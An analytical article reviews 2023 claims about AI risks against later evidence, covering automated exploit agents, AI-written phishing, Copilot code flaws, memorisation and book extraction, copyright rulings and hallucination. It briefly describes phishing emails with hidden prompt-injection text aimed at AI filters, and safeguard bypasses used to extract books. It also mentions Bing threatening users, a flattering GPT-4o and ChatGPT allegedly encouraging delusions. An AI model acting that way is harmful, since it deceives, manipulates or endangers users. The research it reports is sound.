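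By November the whole process could run without a person. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that Google named exploit_agent. It continually compares the code of widely used software before and after each security update to work out what the update fixed, then writes an exploit and launches it against systems that haven't installed the update. Stolen data on the attackers' server suggested that they had targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. The system was fast but left plenty of traces for investigators.

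Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, against a monthly average of eight in 2025. AI probably contributed to the rise, but the count alone doesn't show who found those flaws or how. A large number of exploits can also be less dangerous than it looks. After the makers of the PHP programming language fixed two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits, probably machine-written, appeared within days, and most didn't work.

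Defenders have the same abilities. Google's Big Sleep agent searches software for unknown flaws, and helped find one that attackers were about to use. CodeMender, another Google agent, writes fixes. Unit 42 had a model produce disguised variants of malicious JavaScript and used them to improve its detection of such code by 10 percent. It is hard to say which side gains more. A defender who finds a flaw first can fix it for everyone, but exploit_agent works by reading the fixes, so each published update also shows attackers where to look. The advantage then depends on how quickly people install updates, which AI does little to change.

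### Phishing without the mistakes

HiddenLayer claimed that badly worded phishing messages full of grammatical errors "can now be considered a thing of the past". Its evidence was a picture of one email written by ChatGPT. The email shows that a model can write a fluent phishing message, which nobody now disputes, but not that criminals had stopped sending badly written ones.

Later reports support a weaker version of the claim. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers can largely erase the signs people have relied on to spot phishing, such as poor grammar and a weak grasp of local culture. APT42, an Iranian state-backed group, gave Gemini a target's biography and had it invent a persona the target was likely to answer. It also used Gemini to translate and to explain unfamiliar phrases. Some attackers now have a model exchange several messages with a victim,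 and send the malicious link or file only once the victim trusts them.

There is also clear demand for AI help with phishing. Almost every notable AI tool on sale in underground forums in 2025 advertised it, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. The security company Trend Micro found that since January 2025 criminals had also increasingly used AI site builders to host fake "prove you're human" pages that lead to phishing sites, The Hacker News reported.

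None of this shows how many more people fall for the polished messages. Measuring that would require sending machine-written and human-written emails to comparable groups and counting who clicks. Google's reports include no such comparison, and they don't estimate what share of phishing is AI-written. HiddenLayer's practical conclusion that people need to be more vigilant still holds, because good grammar is now even weaker evidence that a message is honest.

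HiddenLayer also pointed out that scam emails are hard for a filter to catch because both the request and the text can look innocent. For example, a polite message about an unpaid invoice is fraudulent only if the invoice doesn't exist. One campaign used indirect prompt injection to attack the filter itself. Its emails contained hidden text, written for AI scanners, that described the message as a standard, low-risk invoice notification.

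### The Copilot study

HiddenLayer bases its warning about insecure code on a study that it quotes but doesn't name. The quotation closely matches the findings of *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare and Nagappan, 2022). Asare and Nagappan took known security flaws from C and C++ programs, recreated the situations in which human developers had introduced them, and had GitHub's Copilot continue the code. Copilot reproduced the original flaw about 33 percent of the time and the corrected version about 25 percent of the time. Its performance varied by type of flaw and was worse on older flaws.

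HiddenLayer reported that Copilot introduced fewer vulnerabilities than a human overall. Asare and Nagappan concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers, but their study can't support a general comparison. Every test case was one in which a human had made a mistake, so the human failure rate was necessarily 100 percent. A fair comparison would also need cases that humans had got right. In about 42 percent of cases, Copilot wrote code that matched neither the vulnerable version nor the fixed one, and that code might have contained a different flaw.

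Copilot's better results on newer flaws also count against HiddenLayer's statement, if read literally, that these models have "no means of distinguishing between good and bad coding practices". More likely, the model had picked up some good habits from its training code along with the bad ones, but couldn't apply them reliably. A study of ChatGPT summarised in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) similarly found that the model could recognise vulnerabilities in code but kept producing code that contained them.

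Results also depend heavily on what researchers test. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce (2021) had Copilot write 1,689 programs for 89 tasks chosen for their relevance to high-risk weaknesses, a deliberately hard test. Fu and colleagues examined Copilot's code in actual GitHub projects and found weaknesses in around 36 percent of it. Their study is closer to everyday use, but it can't show whether Copilot made the projects less secure because it has no matching human code from them for comparison.

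All these figures describe early tools and should not be applied to the coding agents of 2026. Models that can find a contradictory login rule in someone else's software can presumably find many of the mistakes in their own code, but the ChatGPT result suggests they may not do so unprompted. A programmer can ask for a separate security review of the finished code, but still needs to check the code, as HiddenLayer advised.

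## Leaked prompts, memorised text and false answers

HiddenLayer described two ways a language model can leak data. A provider may store users' prompts and train on them, and a model may reproduce passages from its training text. Part 1 combined the two, warning that one user's prompt could enter the training data and appear in another user's answer. This is possible, but a confidential prompt can leak in much simpler ways.

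### What happens to a prompt

HiddenLayer told people who don't read a provider's terms to assume that the provider logs and stores every request, and to expect at a minimum that the text enters the training data. This is still sensible advice for personal accounts. OpenAI may train on personal-account conversations unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The setting is on by default even for ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers, as OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains. Opting out only affects new conversations, and a user who later gives a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may still release the whole conversation for training.

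Anthropic's terms have moved closer to what HiddenLayer told people to expect. Anthropic used to stand out for not training on consumer chats, but heise online's *Opt-out required* reported that it would start doing so unless users objected. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) gave existing users until October 8, 2025, to decide. If they allow training, Anthropic can keep their data for five years, up from 30 days.

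OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business products, which include ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, unless the customer agrees. Anthropic has separate commercial terms for its Team, Enterprise and developer accounts. HiddenLayer's advice is therefore too broad for a company with a business contract, though the consumer terms still apply when an employee pastes a company document into a personal account. HiddenLayer also warned that many providers might sell prompts to advertisers or research firms, but it didn't name any that had.

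Part 1 said that some big corporations had already banned ChatGPT, again without naming them. The best-known ban came a few weeks later. In May 2023 Bloomberg reported that Samsung had stopped staff from using tools like ChatGPT on company devices after engineers uploaded internal source code to it. Samsung was worried partly because it could not easily retrieve or delete data on another company's servers, which would have been a problem even if OpenAI had never trained on the code.

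Stored conversations can also leak directly, rather than through training. On March 20, 2023, three days before Part 1 came out, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations.

### How a model reproduces its training text

Researchers usually measure memorisation by extraction. They give the model the beginning of a passage from its training data (the prefix) and check whether it continues with the true text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used passages of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), with the first 50 as the prefix.

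Because a model chooses each token with a certain probability, they calculated the chance that it would produce all 50 remaining tokens exactly:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of the correct next token, given all the text before it. Their product, p, shrinks quickly. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 90 percent, p is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1 percent, about one success in a thousand tries. Chance almost never produces such a match. When they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on a novel published after its training, p stayed below 10⁻¹³ percent everywhere except in the copyright notice and some popular quotations, which were presumably in its training data.

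Repetition matters because each time a passage appears, training adjusts the model to make that passage slightly more likely. One adjustment usually has little effect, but many can add up until the true continuation is more likely than any alternative. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this by inserting the same 50 email addresses and phone numbers into a small model's fine-tuning data at different frequencies. They then gave the model the text that came just before each one. They recovered none of the details when each had appeared once, 36 percent at five appearances, 90 percent at ten and 98 percent at fifty.

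Part 1 warned about leaked personal data and access tokens. On this evidence, a phone number typed into a chatbot once is unlikely to resurface, but one at the foot of hundreds of emails could. The exact numbers won't apply to the big commercial models, because Noor and colleagues tested only models with one or two billion parameters, and the number of repetitions needed varied a lot even among those. Larger models generally memorise more, according to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey of the research.

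Developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates from the training data. The survey cites an experiment in which models trained without this step produced ten times as much memorised text. A stronger method, differentially private training, limits how much any single example can change the model and adds random noise. Noor and colleagues recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts when training used this method. But one model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79 to 47 percent, on a test where guessing would get about a third right.

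HiddenLayer correctly remarked, without explaining why, that memorisation is a different problem from overfitting. A model overfits when it does well on its training data but noticeably worse on new data, so developers check for it by comparing average performance on the two. Memorisation concerns particular passages, so an average can hide it. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 percent of passages in a random sample of books, yet it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Stopping training before the model overfitted wouldn't necessarily have prevented that. Training on the same text too many times can, however, cause both problems.

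### Whole books

Cooper and colleagues ran their test on 14 models that anyone can download, using 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. Passages that could be extracted from it covered about 96 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49 percent of *The Alchemist*. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book when given only its first few words.

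Hosted chatbots have safeguards against this, but they don't always work. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four chatbots for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They recovered 76.8 percent of the same book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 percent from xAI's Grok 3 without having to bypass any safeguards. After bypassing safeguards, they recovered 95.8 percent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4 percent from GPT-4.1. Harry Potter is an extreme case, and most of their experiments with other books recovered 10 percent or less. All four models are now old, so these figures may not hold for the chatbots of late 2026.

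In Part 2, HiddenLayer claimed that a model is especially likely to copy when a topic has few sources in the training data. The extraction results suggest the opposite for word-for-word copying. Models are most likely to reproduce popular books, probably because so many copies and quotations of them exist online. Models from Meta, Alibaba and Google had all memorised the same famous passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. None of them had memorised even half a percent of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta at the time. HiddenLayer could still be right about close paraphrase, which these tests don't measure.

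### Was there no law against training on public data?

In Europe, copyright law as well as the GDPR contradicted HiddenLayer's claim that no law stopped providers from training on legal, public data. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets people copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns), unless the rightsholders opt out. For online material, they can opt out in machine-readable form. HiddenLayer raised "the question of consent" without mentioning this option. Two months later, in The Enterprisers Project, Wickens and Janus called for opt-ins or special licences, again without mentioning the opt-out.

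Whether Article 4 covers training a language model is still unsettled. The EU's highest court is considering a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, and an adviser to the court gave his view in November 2026. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He still discussed them, and reasoned that training involves copying but that exempting it would not conflict with the normal exploitation of the works or unreasonably harm their owners. That reasoning favours AI developers, but he was less favourable about chatbots that look up news articles to answer a question. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may* (2026) reported his view that Gemini's use of such articles may breach copyright rules. The court doesn't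 have to follow his opinion.

In the United States the issue is fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. No court had decided by March 2023 whether it covered AI training, so HiddenLayer was presenting an open question as settled. Two federal judges ruled on language models in June 2025, and both sided with the developer on training. In the case against Anthropic, the judge found that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reported that the settlement won approval in July 2026 and called it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. That is misleading, because the judge had objected to the piracy, not the training, which is also why HiddenLayer's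 condition that the data be "legal" turned out to be very important.

Meta won the other case, and in June 2026 the authors asked the judge for permission to appeal, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). As Ahmed and colleagues point out, both judges noted that the authors hadn't shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Evidence like the Harry Potter results could therefore change the outcome of later cases, at least for heavily memorised works. A German court went further in a case that the music rights organisation GEMA brought against OpenAI, ruling that both a model's output and the memorised text inside the model can infringe copyright. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026. If it stands, publishing a model for download could count as distributing every work the model has memorised.

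On September 29, 2026, the first US appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The court upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over Ross Intelligence, which it had sued in 2020 for using its summaries of legal points to build a competing AI search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case. The decision therefore doesn't overrule the 2025 judgments, though lawyers expect others to use its reasoning. A larger group of copyright cases against OpenAI is pending in New York. In October the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, urged the judge there to reject fair use because developers can now buy licences for training data.

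### Why models give false answers

HiddenLayer's example of a poem in an author's style raises a weaker copyright issue, since copyright protects particular wording and not style. But the ability to imitate a style helps explain false answers. A model learns what a biography, a citation or a web address looks like from many examples. If a fact appears often in the training text, the most likely continuation is usually true, but the model can still produce text in the right form when the fact appears once or never. HiddenLayer described a privacy researcher whom ChatGPT wrongly declared dead, with invented links to his obituaries. Biographies often end with a death, and newspaper web addresses follow a pattern, so ChatGPT could produce both the false claim and the links without a real source.

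HiddenLayer gave a different explanation, writing that AI "cannot distinguish between reality and fiction", so a model trained on a mixture of both may give one when the user wants the other. Its next example, Meta's Galactica, undermines this explanation. Galactica was trained on scientific articles and textbooks, which HiddenLayer thought had probably been carefully vetted, but it still invented papers and authors. A model can combine true sentences into a false one, so removing fiction from the training data doesn't prevent false answers.

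Training and testing can also encourage guessing. Suppose a test awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so developers who optimise for such tests will get models that guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess earns 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8 points on average, and the model scores better by saying "I don't know".

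Leading models now differ widely in how often they guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions and, among those a model doesn't get right, measures the share it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. In November 2026 it reported 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October the rates were 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

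These rates cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so they are not overall error rates. If a model answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59 percent would mean about 24 wrong answers among the other 40, and a rate of 4 percent would mean one or two. A model that refused to answer anything would have a rate of zero, so readers also need the number of correct answers to interpret the figure.

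Still, a model that answers many questions correctly and almost never guesses on the rest must have some way of identifying which ones it can answer. HiddenLayer's statement that LLMs can't distinguish fact from fiction is therefore too strong for the best models of 2026. But even these models may state a falsehood confidently because their training text repeated it often, and a user can't tell from the tone of an answer whether this has happened. HiddenLayer's advice to check important claims still applies, particularly to models that guess half the time.

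### Tay, Koko, Bing and the web

HiddenLayer used Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, to warn about models that keep learning from their users. People on Twitter sent Tay abusive messages, it began producing racist ones, and Microsoft shut it down within a day. Later big chatbots mostly avoid this because developers collect conversations first and train on them later. User feedback can still make a model worse more gradually. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

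HiddenLayer had criticised Koko, a mental health service, for poorly disclosing that AI had written replies to its users. Koko said users rated those replies more highly than human ones. HiddenLayer's warning about emotional support proved justified, but disclosure does not stop people from seeking that support from chatbots knowingly, as they now do. In October 2026, Tech Policy Press reported, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had encouraged delusions and had assisted or failed to discourage suicide. The courts have not yet ruled on those claims. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users.

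Bing's chatbot insulted users, threatened one and declared its love for another. In February 2023, before Part 2 appeared, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges because long ones tended to confuse the model. It later relaxed the limit. HiddenLayer didn't mention the limit, and its label "psychotic" made a fault that Microsoft could partly control sound like a mental illness.

HiddenLayer's last warning was that machine-written text would fill the web and that models trained on it would get steadily worse. The second claim has some experimental support. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each model learns only from the output of the one before, rare material disappears first and the text eventually turns into nonsense. But developers don't train models that way. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that the decline stops if the original human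 text stays in the training data and the machine-written text is added to it. Models have improved greatly since 2023 despite all the machine-written text online, so the "ever-lasting quality-degrading circle" that HiddenLayer feared has not happened. The warning has held up better for readers, who have to search through that text themselves.
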